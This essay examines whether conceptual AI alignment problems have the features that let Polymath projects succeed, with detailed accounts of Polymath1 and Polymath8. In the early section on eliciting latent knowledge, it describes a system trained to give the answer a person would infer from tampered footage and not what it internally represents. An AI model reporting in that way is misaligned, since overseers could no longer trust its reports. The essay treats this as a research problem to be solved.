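# Whether Conceptual Alignment Problems Have the Structure That Made Polymath Succeed

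## The question and the features to look for

A Polymath project is an online attempt to solve one mathematical problem, in which anyone can take part by posting short public comments. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first on his blog in January 2009, and in about six weeks its participants found a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, counts 15 further projects over the next decade. Mathematicians still use the format. Kalai (2026), in *Polymath News and AI*, reported that Gowers had recently proposed a project in group theory, and that he himself planned to combine Polymath projects with AI, together with Nissan Hajaj and Ido Kaminer.

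AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of its problems are theoretical and superficially resemble open problems in mathematics. Strangers have settled a question in combinatorics through a comment section, so they might be able to settle some of these problems too. That depends on whether people can work on alignment problems in the same way, or whether progress comes only when one researcher or a small team finds a new way to pose them.

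### Conceptual problems in alignment

An alignment problem is conceptual when part of the work is to find the right definitions or the right question. For example, a team that wants a chatbot to be honest has to decide first what it would mean for the chatbot to believe one thing and say another. Getting a chatbot to invent fewer citations may also be hard, but a team can measure progress by counting the false citations before and after each change. A problem's framing is the choice of definitions, assumptions and question that turns a vague concern into a problem, and in a conceptual problem that choice is still open.

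Agent foundations is the search for mathematical accounts of agency, decision, belief and abstraction for use in aligning AI. One of its questions is how a program should choose when the programs it deals with can read its source code. Another is what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory is little help with the second question because it assigns probability 1 to every provable statement from the outset, so researchers have to propose new definitions before they can look for theorems.

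Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. Suppose a system watches a vault through a camera and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief tapes a photograph of the vault over the lens. The footage looks normal, but the system may well represent the theft internally, since the theft explains the footage. If people train the system by grading its answers against what they see on the screen, they may teach it to give the answer a person would infer from the screen. The goal of ELK is a training method that instead produces the answer matching what the system represents. ELK was the subject of a public contest in 2022.

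### What Gowers proposed

Mathematics already had large collaborations before 2009. Many people had worked on the classification of the finite simple groups, and thousands of idle PCs had searched for large primes. *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, quotes most of Gowers's essay of the same title and adds comments. Gowers set the existing cases aside because their work divides up in advance. He asked about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", and whether one, two or three people is the best number to tackle it. Polymath was therefore not originally meant as a way to divide labour. In an October 2009 article for *Nature*, excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen wrote that the conventional goal was to solve an open problem and the more ambitious one was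 to do research in a new way.

Nielsen compared the proposal with open-source software, where nobody plans the whole division of labour beforehand and tasks arise as they are needed. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who joined the first project, wanted something closer to an ordinary division of labour. In a comment on Gowers's post, which Hartnett quotes, Tao wrote that the key was to find problems that could "generate a number of simpler sub-problems", most of which people could work on in parallel. If Tao was right, an alignment problem that nobody can yet break into pieces is a poor candidate, but if Gowers was right, it may still be a good one, provided that one person's small remark helps the next person make progress.

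Gowers did not claim to know that the method would work, but he expected three advantages. First, solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and the more people think about it, the more likely it is that one of them will be lucky. Second, a large group knows more than one or two people do. Somebody may notice that a speculative idea resembles a technique that worked elsewhere, or point out that a proposed lemma is false, which a person working alone might need weeks to discover. Finally, people do research differently, so in an open project some can propose ideas while others find faults in them or fill in the details.

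A collaboration needs only a good number of capable people to benefit from luck and variety of style, but to benefit from breadth of knowledge it also needs a stock of settled results. If someone has already stated a lemma precisely and refuted it, a mathematician who knows this can tell the others that it is false. This is harder to do when the terms are still in dispute.

The essay closed with twelve ground rules. Comments were to be short and not too technical, at least at first, and closer to feasibility studies than to finished arguments. Half-formed ideas were welcome. Participants who felt sure they could answer a question by working alone for a couple of weeks were instead to explain briefly why it looked answerable and see whether the group could answer it sooner. Gowers hoped that every big idea would break down into a sequence of small ones, and that nobody would have to think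 all that hard. Technical work would be useful mainly as a module, a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof.

He called these rules guesses, and the rule against private work was soon relaxed. The Polymath Blog's *General polymath rules*, from later in 2009, allow participants to go away to think or compute at length, especially late in a project, so long as they tell the others. The ideal comment became a "quantum of progress", meaning a new insight, possibly a negative one, small enough for others to absorb.

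Open-source software gives a reason for caution about how much small contributions add. Nielsen cited a study in which the number of contributions of length *l*, in lines of code, fell roughly as *l* to the power −1.13. One-line changes were the most common, but at that exponent long contributions still supply most of the code. Nielsen guessed that the short ones matter for momentum and morale. An open project can therefore attract many comments while a few people supply most of its content, so the number of participants it reports may overstate how widely the work was shared.

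Gowers also wanted a problem between two extremes. He doubted that many people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, or that anybody would bother with a minor, specialised problem. He thought it important to present the problem along with a preliminary idea of his own for solving it, and to show where that idea got stuck. If somebody immediately persuaded him that the idea was hopeless, he would count that as a gain, because he could stop thinking about it.

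### Nielsen on shared methods

Nielsen returned to the choice of problem in his 2011 book *Reinventing Discovery*. He wrote that for collaboration to scale up, "participants must share a body of knowledge and techniques", which he called a shared praxis. According to a review of the book in *Physics Today*, online communities above a critical size can become much better at solving problems together when their discipline has a shared praxis.

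One of Nielsen's examples is the puzzle of laying dominoes on a chessboard, each covering two adjacent squares, so that only two diagonally opposite corners stay bare. This is impossible because each domino covers one black square and one white, but the two corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other to cover. Few people find this argument quickly, but nearly everybody accepts it on hearing it. Nielsen held that successful collaborations depend on insights being easier to recognise than to have, because the whole group can then adopt the best idea any member has.

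His contrasting case is a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus. They gave students profiles of three fictional candidates for student president, one of them clearly the most attractive. Among students who read full profiles, 67 per cent preferred that candidate before discussing the choice in groups of four, and 85 per cent did afterwards. In a second version, each student received only part of the information, which made a weaker candidate look better, though each group together still had all of it. With discussion, support for the weaker candidate rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and support for the best one fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

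Nielsen blamed some of this on poor process, since the students could have started by pooling what they knew. But he argued that no process would get a student who loves to drink and party to agree with one who opposes drinking on religious grounds. They have no shared way to settle their disagreement, which is not about facts.

The book's closest example to a conceptual alignment problem is quantum gravity, the search for a theory that unites quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists could not yet do the experiments, and the choice of starting assumptions had become partly a matter of taste. Nielsen thought large groups could collaborate on it only within each rival camp. The reviewer for Inside Story made the stronger claim that people without a shared praxis cannot agree on the nature of the problem.

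Nielsen's claim rests on a few examples he chose himself, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a tested law. His notion of "shared" is also rather coarse. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) summarises a finer account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In Kitcher's account, a mathematical practice consists of a language and four things its members agree on: the statements they accept, the forms of reasoning they accept, the questions they think important, and their views on matters such as standards of proof. People can share only some of these. For example, two researchers may agree entirely about what counts as a proof but disagree about which theorems are worth proving.

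### Six features for comparing the cases

The six features to look for are an editorial selection based on Gowers's essay, Nielsen's argument and the later Polymath rules. Neither Gowers nor Nielsen drew up such a list.

1. The target stays fixed. What counts as a solution is the same at the end as at the start, just as a crossword grid does not change while people fill it in.
2. There is a quick check. A competent outsider can soon tell whether a contribution is right, as anyone can test a key by trying it in the lock.
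3. Participants share a language and techniques. Two cooks who have never met can work from one recipe because both know what "simmer" means.
4. Results work as modules. A cyclist can fit a new wheel without knowing how the factory built it.
5. The project opens with a plan that outsiders can attack. A proposed route for a family trip draws sharper objections than the bare question of where to go.
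6. Partial results keep their value if the main attack fails. A search party that does not find the lost hiker still knows which valleys to leave out tomorrow.

These features are matters of degree, and mathematics does not always have them strongly. For example, participants may agree completely on what a correct proof is and still wait a long time to learn whether they have one. Open discussion produces a great deal that is tentative or wrong. Martin and Pease looked at a mini-polymath, a short project on a competition problem, and found that only 24 per cent of its 174 comments went into developing the final proof; another 33 per cent were examples. In their sample of discussions on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, 37 per cent contained an acknowledged error. In the Polymath projects, moderators had to sort through the contributions, and Hartnett describes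 their checking as a bottleneck that eventually led Tao to look to software for verifying proofs.

Mathematicians also sometimes revise their definitions and conjectures as they work. Leonhard Euler conjectured that in any polyhedron the number of vertices, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A solid in the shape of a picture frame has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians can respond by abandoning the conjecture or by tightening the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude the frame, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos called monster-barring. Sometimes they can remove a counterexample by counting differently. Kepler's star-polyhedron gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are star-shaped pentagons, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if they are triangles. As Martin and Pease explain, Lakatos used such histories to argue that counterexamples change concepts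 and conjectures as well as proofs. Mathematics and conceptual alignment problems can therefore both require revising definitions, but they may differ in how much of the work consists of such revision and in whether people can agree when to stop.

The Polymath Blog allows for this up to a point. Most projects had aimed at solving a problem, but the blog's rules mention the "collaborative formulation of conjectures" as something a future project might attempt. The rules also treat failed approaches as useful, because the reason for a failure often gives a clue to the right approach. They provide for writing up results that are too inconclusive for formal publication.

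The list omits credit and leadership, although both affect whether people take part. Gowers answered the fear of stolen ideas by arguing that a public record shows who thought of what, so participants would worry more about posting too late. Nielsen observed that every successful open project has somebody at its centre who spends a great deal of time building and maintaining the community. Organisers can try to supply credit and leadership for any problem. The six features depend more on the problem itself and on its framing, and the framing can change. One person's good definition may give a problem a fixed target and a usable check that it lacked, and many others can then work on it. In each case, it therefore matters who supplied a feature and when, as well as whether the feature was present.

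## Polymath1 and the density Hales–Jewett theorem

Gowers's first project, now called Polymath1, sought a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved in a paper published in 1991. The participants therefore began with a precise statement that they knew to be true, and they agreed on what would count as a proof. They did not know how to prove it by elementary means, and they changed their approach several times.

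### The theorem

The set [k]^n consists of all strings of length n made from the symbols 1 to k. Its k^n members are called points. For example, [3]^2 has nine points, from 11 to 33, which can be arranged in a 3-by-3 grid.

A combinatorial line comes from a template, a string with a wildcard, written x, in at least one position. Setting every wildcard to 1, then to 2, and so on up to k gives the k points of the line. In the 3-by-3 grid, the template 1x gives the row 11, 12, 13, and x2 gives the column 12, 22, 32. The template xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33, because all the wildcards change together. Each of the two positions can hold 1, 2, 3 or x, which makes 16 strings. Nine of them have no wildcard, so there are seven lines: three rows, three columns and one diagonal. The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) is not a combinatorial line, because its first symbol goes up as its second goes down.

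The largest set in this grid that contains no complete line has six points. Removing 11, 23 and 32 leaves such a set, because every row and every column then lacks one point and the diagonal lacks 11. No line-free set can have seven points, because the three rows do not overlap and each must lose at least one point.

A line-free set can fill much of a small grid, such as six points out of nine, but it cannot fill much of a large one. For any k and any fraction δ above 0, once n is large enough, every subset of [k]^n with at least a fraction δ of the points contains a combinatorial line. This is the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010), Gowers compared it to "playing a sort of solitaire tic-tac-toe and trying to lose". If the board has enough dimensions, the player soon completes a line despite trying to avoid it.

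The density Hales–Jewett theorem implies Szemerédi's theorem, a famous 1975 result that any set containing a fixed fraction of the whole numbers up to N contains an evenly spaced sequence of any chosen length, provided N is large enough. The implication holds because every combinatorial line becomes an evenly spaced sequence when its strings are read as numbers. For example, with the digits 0 to 9 as symbols, the template 3x4x gives the line 3040, 3141, 3242 and so on up to 3949, ten numbers that rise in steps of 101.

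### The known proof and Gowers's plan

Furstenberg and Katznelson had used ergodic theory, which studies the average behaviour of systems over a long time. Their proof does not show how large n has to be. It could not do so even in principle, because such proofs depend on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), which the participants published under the collective pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath, gives this as one reason for wanting an elementary proof. Another is that mathematicians had learned something from each of the four main approaches to Szemerédi's theorem, and a new proof of the stronger theorem would add a fifth.

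*Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, by Nielsen, describes how Gowers posted the problem on his blog on 1 February 2009, together with his rules and 38 short observations. He asked only about k = 3 and suggested one strategy. The news article *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* reports that he had not managed to make it work on his own. An explanation of why the strategy failed would also have counted as success. Even so, Gowers put the chances of success at "substantially less than 100%" (Nielsen 2009, *The Polymath project*).

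The strategy relied on the triangle removal lemma, a result about graphs. A graph consists of vertices and edges that join pairs of them, and a triangle is three vertices that are all joined to each other. According to the lemma, if a graph with N vertices has very few triangles compared with N³, then removing a small number of edges compared with N² can eliminate them all.

József Solymosi had used the lemma to prove that any set containing a fixed fraction of a large square grid contains a corner, according to the lecture notes *triangle deletion*. A corner is a set of three grid points that form a right-angled triangle with two equal sides along the grid. For the proof, let the vertices of a graph be the rows, columns and diagonals of the grid, and join two of them when they cross at a point of the set. Each point then produces a trivial triangle, made of the row, column and diagonal through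 it, while any other triangle gives a corner. The trivial triangles share no edges, so destroying them all means removing many edges, at least one for each point. By the lemma, the graph must then have too many triangles for all of them to be trivial, so the set contains a corner.

Strings of 1s, 2s and 3s give a similar graph. Each vertex is a set of positions assigned to one of the symbols. If a set for the 1s and a set for the 2s do not overlap, they determine a string, with 3s in the remaining positions. An edge joins the two sets if that string belongs to the set under study, and the same rule applies to the other pairs of symbols. A triangle is then three sets, one for each symbol, that do not overlap, and any positions left over are the wildcards of a line.

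This graph has too few edges for the lemma to be useful when applied directly. There are 4^n ways to choose two sets of positions, but only 3^n of these choices avoid an overlap. For strings of length 20 that is already about 0.3 per cent of the pairs, and the share keeps shrinking as n grows. The lemma allows the removal of a small fraction of all possible pairs, and in a graph this sparse that fraction is enough to include every edge.

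### The density increment and a change of measure

The participants continued to pursue triangle removal for a time. The Polymath1 wiki, where they collected background and partial results, lists one thread for that approach and another for possible proof strategies. They eventually succeeded with a density-increment argument, a method Klaus Roth had pioneered for evenly spaced sequences of length 3.

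The argument assumes that a set fills a fraction δ of the grid and contains no line. The aim is to find a subspace, a part of the grid built like a smaller copy of the whole, in which the set fills a noticeably larger fraction. The set has no line there either, so the step can be repeated. If the set began at 30 per cent and gained at least 5 percentage points each time, it would pass 100 per cent after fifteen rounds, which is impossible, so the set must contain a line.

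Proofs of this kind usually also show that a dense set contains at least a fixed fraction of all the structures in question. This is false for combinatorial lines counted in the ordinary way, even with two symbols. Consider strings of 300 symbols, each a 1 or a 2. A typical string has about 150 of each. A typical template has about 100 fixed 1s, 100 fixed 2s and 100 wildcards, so one point on its line has about 200 1s and 100 2s, and the other has about 100 1s and 200 2s. The strings with a nearly even split therefore make up almost the whole grid but contain almost none of its lines.

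The participants responded by weighting the strings differently. Under what they called the equal-slices measure, one first picks the number of 1s at random, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then picks their positions at random. Strings with 200 1s therefore have the same total weight as strings with 150. With more symbols, every combination of symbol counts that adds up to n is equally likely.

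With this measure the missing statement becomes true, and for two symbols the proof is short. Changing a string of 2s into 1s one position at a time, in random order, gives a sequence of n + 1 strings. Any two of them form a line, with the positions that changed between them as the wildcards. If the set has equal-slices density δ, it contains on average a fraction δ of such a sequence. Two strings drawn at random from the sequence both belong to the set with probability at least δ², because the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. Polymath took the idea from a classical proof of Sperner's theorem, which is essentially the two-symbol case.

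### The finished proof

This result about two symbols drives the proof for three. Take any string z of 1s, 2s and 3s. Change all its 3s to 1s to get one new string, or all its 3s to 2s to get another. Together with z, these two strings form a combinatorial line. If both belong to a line-free set, then z cannot belong to it. By the δ² result, there are many strings z that the set has to avoid for this reason, so it must fill more of the remainder. For example, a set that covers 30 per cent of the grid and has to avoid 9 per cent of it covers about 33 per cent of what is left. (The proof first moves to a subspace in which the set has enough of the strings that contain no 3s, so that the result about two symbols applies.)

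A string belongs to the region that the set avoids if it meets two conditions, one unaffected by exchanging 1s and 3s and the other by exchanging 2s and 3s. Regions of this kind can be divided, apart from a small remainder, into subspaces. The set must be denser than before in at least one of these subspaces, which gives the required increment. This part of the proof is modeled on a method that Miklós Ajtai and Szemerédi had devised for corners.

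The participants had expected k = 3 to be the manageable case. All four earlier approaches to Szemerédi's theorem had run into serious extra difficulties beyond sequences of length 3. This time the extension to larger k was straightforward, because the argument for k symbols can use the theorem for k − 1 symbols in place of the two-symbol result. Polymath says it does not fully understand why, and suggests that the theorem may sit at a "natural level of generality". The paper also contains the first bounds on n, though they are enormous. For k = 3 it is enough for n to be a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on) of height proportional to 1/δ², and a tower of height 4 is 65,536.

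Between February and March, the participants had thus switched from triangle removal to density increments, and from the ordinary measure to equal slices. The project's stated aim also grew. According to the Polymath1 wiki, the aim was at first to explore Gowers's approach to k = 3, and fairly soon it was to find any combinatorial argument. In the end the participants proved the theorem for all k. But the theorem itself stayed the same, and at each stage an outsider could have looked up the statement they were trying to prove in a paper from 1991.

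The switch to equal slices is the part of Polymath1 most like work on a conceptual alignment problem. The participants found that their notion of a dense set was wrong for the argument, so they replaced it. They could tell that the replacement was good because it helped to prove a theorem they had not chosen to suit it. Someone who proposes a new definition of honesty for a chatbot may have no such theorem to test it on.

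### How the discussion went

Solymosi, Tao and Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, were among the first to reply to Gowers, according to the news pages of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009). Within a week there were hundreds of comments. In *Update on the polymath project*, Nielsen (2009) described excellent mathematicians following up every small lead and watching many ideas fail, while a larger picture emerged very slowly.

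Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions…’*, studied the record from a sociologist's point of view and cited comments by number. He traced an early exchange, from suggestion to objection to repair, about the discussion itself, which had become hard to follow because the blog displayed every comment in a single list. In comment 30, and in a remark by Dyer after comment 34, participants began to pick out separate lines of thought. Tao agreed that they were reaching the limits of the software, but he wanted to keep ideas flowing into "the single massive thread", since "it can be sorted out later". The next day, in comment 60, Gowers tried a compromise by putting a thread title on his own remark, and later contributors did the same.

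After more discussion and a poll, Gowers divided the mathematics among separate posts on his blog and Tao's. To avoid repeating comment numbers across posts, he and Tao started each new thread at a new multiple of 100. Barany considered this kind of organising a substantial part of the work. Contributors were posting more than twenty comments a day, and somebody had to keep summarising them.

The mathematics went through similar cycles. The Polymath1 wiki preserves a first outline of a density-increment argument, with a note that it "ultimately didn't work", and a second outline that seemed correct but needed more checking. Participants also announced ideas before writing them up. On 24 February, in comment 803.3, Gowers wrote "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)".

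On 10 March, 37 days after the start, Gowers announced in a post titled "Problem solved (probably)" that he was confident of a proof. The participants posted their paper in October, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2012 (Math-Net.Ru). The quick checking listed among the six features therefore applied only to individual steps. A participant could refute a proposed lemma within the hour, but the complete argument was scattered over hundreds of comments and took months to assemble.

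People who had not taken part in Polymath1 could also use its proof. *Polymath's combinatorial proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) is an exposition that its author wrote partly to become familiar with the argument. *A simple proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) follows the same model but is considerably simpler, and it puts one crucial step into a more general setting. The mathematician Tim Austin took some inspiration from a few comments in the unfinished discussion and found another new proof by ergodic methods, which he released in March 2009.

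### Exact values for small grids

Four days after Gowers opened the discussion, Tao started one on his own blog about the related question of exactly how large a line-free set can be when n is small. For k = 3 and n = 2 the answer is six, as shown above. *Density Hales-Jewett and Moser numbers* (Polymath 2010) gives the values up to n = 6.

| n | Points in the grid | Largest line-free set | Share of the grid |
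|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 62% |
| 6 | 729 | 450 | 62% |

This work is easy to divide. Establishing each value requires an example of a line-free set of that size and an argument that no larger one exists, and different people can work on the two. Anyone can check an example by going through the lines, by hand or by computer.

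The answer for one n also gives an upper bound for the next. The first symbol of each string divides a grid into three slices, each a copy of the next smaller grid, so a line-free set can have at most three times as many points as the largest one in that smaller grid. For n = 6 the bound is 3 × 150 = 450, and a single example with 450 points shows that 450 is the maximum. The person who finds the example can use the value 150 without knowing how others proved it. For n = 4 the same reasoning gives only 54, and lowering the bound to 52 takes a further argument.

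Participants kept the best known bounds in a shared spreadsheet and used computers for part of the search. On the Polymath1 wiki, they invited casual visitors to help with the bibliography or suggest a way to speed up the project's genetic algorithm, a search program that combines and alters good solutions to find better ones. This work was much closer to the parallel sub-problems Tao had hoped for than the search for a proof was.

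The thread gradually took on other questions, including one about Moser numbers, for which the other diagonal of the grid (13, 22, 31) also counts as a line. The six-point set described earlier contains that diagonal, so it no longer qualifies, but removing 11, 22 and 33 instead leaves six points that contain no line. Results like these would have kept their value if the main proof had failed. But as Nielsen noted, the thread's goals were open-ended, so no announcement could mark its success the way Gowers's post of 10 March did for the proof.

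### Who did the work

Counts of participation in Polymath1 vary with the period and what people counted. Nielsen read the comments for mathematical content, and on one occasion used the project's timeline of notable contributions. For *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues collected every post they could find through the wiki's links.

| Source | Period in 2009 | Comments | People |
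|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | First 24 hours | 24 | 6 |
| Nielsen | First week | Nearly 300 substantive | About 14 |
| Nielsen | 1 February to 10 March | About 800 mathematical | 27 |
| Nielsen | First seven weeks | More than 1,000 mathematical | 23 on the timeline |
| Gargiulo and colleagues | 1 February to 4 July | 1,867 posts in all | 118 |

The 800 comments ran to 170,000 words. Twenty-seven people is a very large team for mathematics, but Gowers had hoped for more. He had expected dozens of contributors, and wrote that "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

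This invites the objection that Polymath1 was an ordinary expert collaboration conducted in public. According to Scientific American, most of the work came from six professional mathematicians, the kind of specialists one would have expected to tackle such a problem anyway. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the most active tenth of contributors, about a dozen people, wrote 80 per cent of the posts. Barany's qualitative evidence also supports this objection. In his reading, the running assessments of Gowers and Tao shaped the course of the research particularly strongly, and one participant complained good-humouredly that it was hard to keep up with them.

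The usual reply comes from Cranshaw and Kittur's *The polymath project* (2011), which combines a history of the project with statistical analysis. According to the summary in Varshney's *Toward a comparative cognitive history* (2012), they found that a small fraction of contributors, notably Gowers and Tao, created most of the content, but almost all contributed something that influenced the deduction. Cranshaw and Kittur also reconstructed which comments referred to which others. In the resulting network, the largest connected group contains 299 comments, and many of the comments outside it led nowhere.

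Word and post counts give little weight to the kind of help Gowers had hoped for, a short comment that saves someone weeks of work on a hopeless idea. Gargiulo and colleagues tried to measure influence more directly. They searched each post for terms from a list of 25,035 mathematical concepts, and gave high scores to posts whose concepts were new to the recent discussion and came up again later. In Polymath1, the most active group wrote more high-scoring posts than its share of all posts would predict. This is evidence that the main new ideas did not come from occasional visitors. But the score depends on vocabulary, so a post that refuted a lemma using only the lemma's own terms would score low.

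Gargiulo and colleagues also found that the number of posts in a day increased faster than the number of people active that day. In Polymath1, days with twice as many active people had about two and a half times as many posts. They interpret this as a sign that occasional participants make regular ones more productive. The cause could equally be a promising idea that attracts occasional participants and keeps regular ones busy at the same time.

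The evidence supports the claim that minor contributors affected the course of the work, but it does not show that the project would have failed without them. The small size of the core group also does not show that open collaboration suits only a few people. As Barany notes, Gowers admitted at the outset that this problem would shut out many people who might otherwise have taken part.

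## Later open mathematics projects that advanced or stalled

After Polymath1, mathematicians opened fifteen more numbered Polymath projects. Nearly all had a precise target and participants who agreed on what counts as a proof, and some attracted as many people as the first. Most still fell short of their target, so even in mathematics, a fixed target and a shared standard of proof were not enough to ensure success.

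### Prime gaps and Polymath8

The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed distance. Zhang wrote that his number was not the best possible and left others to lower it.

A week after the preprint appeared, Mark Lewko remarked on MathOverflow that replacing one crude estimate would lower the bound on prime gaps to 63,374,611. Scott Morrison reached 59,470,640 in a blog post, and readers began adding small improvements in the comments. In June they agreed to make his post, retroactively, the first thread of Polymath8. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers recollections from ten participants and onlookers.

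Zhang's argument starts from a pattern such as (0, 2, 6), which stands for any three numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6, like 5, 7, 11 or 11, 13, 17. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is useless, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. A pattern is admissible if no prime rules it out in this way, and its diameter is the distance from its first entry to its last. Zhang showed that for any admissible pattern with at least 3,500,000 entries, infinitely many shifted copies contain two or more primes. Those primes cannot be further apart than the diameter, and he had a pattern of that length with a diameter below 70,000,000.

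Making the argument work for a smaller k would therefore allow a shorter pattern and give a smaller bound. The value of k depends on how evenly primes are known to be spread over the possible remainders on division by a given number. For example, about a quarter of all primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, which are their remainders on division by 10. Zhang needed much more delicate facts of this sort, which he obtained from three kinds of estimate, called Types I, II and III.

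By the middle of June the participants had formed five groups. One worked on the Type I and II estimates and another on Type III. A third combined these estimates into a single statement about how primes are distributed. The fourth used a sieve, a method of detecting primes by removing multiples of smaller numbers, to turn that statement into a value of k. The fifth searched for the narrowest admissible pattern with k entries. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. Whenever an early group improved its estimate, the later groups used the improvement to get a new bound, and for several weeks they made progress every day.

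| Stage | k | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Morrison's blog post | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| First numerical tuning of k | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better weighting in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Constants from a preprint by János Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |
| Maynard, autumn 2013 | 105 | 600 |
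| End of the second phase, 2014 | 50 | 246 |

The participants also automated the links between the groups. A database recorded the narrowest known pattern for every k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code converted a better estimate into a new k, so someone who knew only one part of the argument could see how much an improvement helped the overall result. Andrew Sutherland, a specialist in computation at MIT, joined because the search for narrow patterns was essentially self-contained and looked suited to algorithms he knew.

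The parts depended on each other to some extent. When k fell to about 6,000, a previously negligible error term became significant, and Pintz had to find a better way to truncate the sieve. Wouter Castryck, who worked on patterns, was a little disappointed when the other groups reduced k so far that his group's computational methods were no longer needed.

The first paper ran to 163 pages, three times the length of Zhang's. Tao noted that no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research, but Castryck was somewhat uncomfortable being an author of a proof he did not fully understand. Checking the paper was also a large job, and harder to divide than the research had been. Emmanuel Kowalski checked the draft line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees later found a few more slips. Kowalski thought that a paper of this length, if written by loosely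 organised groups without a strong leader like Tao, could face serious doubts about its correctness.

Sutherland listed four things that made the problem suitable. It was famous enough to attract people, it had a clear goal with a number to measure progress, it split into more or less independent sub-problems, and it had a leader who could see the whole picture. He thought these were sufficient in this case but did not claim that every project needs all four. It probably also helped, though he did not list it, that the participants started from a complete proof and had to find out how far Zhang's method could go. The Polymath1 participants did not know at first whether their method would work at all.

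### Maynard's separate advance

James Maynard had been studying related problems as a graduate student when Zhang's result came out. He read the Polymath posts but meant to stay away from the project's topic to avoid competing with it. Then he returned to an idea he'd had several months earlier for modifying the sieve, and saw how to overcome the obstacle that had stopped him. In the autumn of 2013, while the Polymath8 participants were proofreading their paper, he announced a bound of 700 and soon corrected it to 600.

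Maynard's method did not need the new estimates on the distribution of primes, which were the most difficult and novel part of Zhang's proof. Three of the five groups had spent the summer refining or combining those estimates. When work is divided this way, each group has a good reason to improve its own part and little reason to ask whether the part is necessary. Tao, who was leading the project, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, although without Maynard's precise numbers, so the new idea did not come only from outside the project.

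The project then took up the new method, with Maynard's help. Participants made his code faster and ran it on more powerful computers, which lowered the bound from 600 to 300. Further technical work lowered it to 246. Maynard had known his numbers were not fully optimised and was pleased that others wanted to improve them.

The second phase also had a harder goal. Maynard's method gives a bound of 12 if one assumes an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes. To get below 12, the participants needed a measure of the sieve's efficiency to exceed 2 for patterns of four numbers. They raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. After several weeks they found that they could allow a slightly wider class of functions in the sieve, although this change partly lowered the quantity they were optimising. The net result was 2.018, which gave a bound of 8 on a stronger form of the conjecture.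 With patterns of three numbers they later reached 6, the diameter of (0, 2, 6), and a known limitation of sieves rules out anything lower by this route. The group found a new idea when tuning stopped working, but the idea concerned a quantity that they already knew from Maynard's framing they had to improve.

When Tao and others proposed the project, some mathematicians objected that it would discourage people from working on the subject independently. Tao later cited a long series of outside preprints as evidence that this had not happened. Maynard's initial wish to avoid the project's topic suggests that the worry had some basis, but he later worked on it anyway and found the better method while working alone.

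### The record of the numbered projects

Polymath8 was one of the clearer successes. The table gives the target of each numbered project and what the project itself achieved.

| Project | Opened | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 | An elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | Proved |
| 2 | 2009 | Show that every explicitly defined Banach space contains one of the classical sequence spaces | Stalled |
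| 3 | 2010 | A polynomial bound on the number of steps between corners of a polytope | Stalled |
| 4 | 2009 | A faster way to find large primes without using chance | Partial result; no faster method |
| 5 | 2009 | The Erdős discrepancy problem | Stalled; Tao used its reduction in 2015 |
| 6 | 2011 | Better bounds in Roth's theorem on evenly spaced triples | Stalled |
| 7 | 2012 | The hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled; a later paper used some of its ideas |
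| 8 | 2013 | Lower Zhang's bound on prime gaps | Lowered to 4,680, then to 246 |
| 9 | 2013 | Explore an approach of Gowers's to P versus NP | No proof |
| 10 | 2015 | The sunflower conjecture on families of sets | Stalled |
| 11 | 2016 | Frankl's union-closed sets conjecture | Stalled |
| 12 | 2017 | Rota's basis conjecture | Stalled |
| 13 | 2017 | Show that random dice beat one another in cycles as often as chance suggests | Proved for one model of random dice |
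| 14 | 2017 | Decide whether a certain kind of length function exists on free groups | Settled |
| 15 | 2018 | Lower the upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | Lowered from 0.5 to 0.22 |
| 16 | 2018 | Simplify the proof that colouring the plane takes at least five colours | Smaller examples that prove the same bound |

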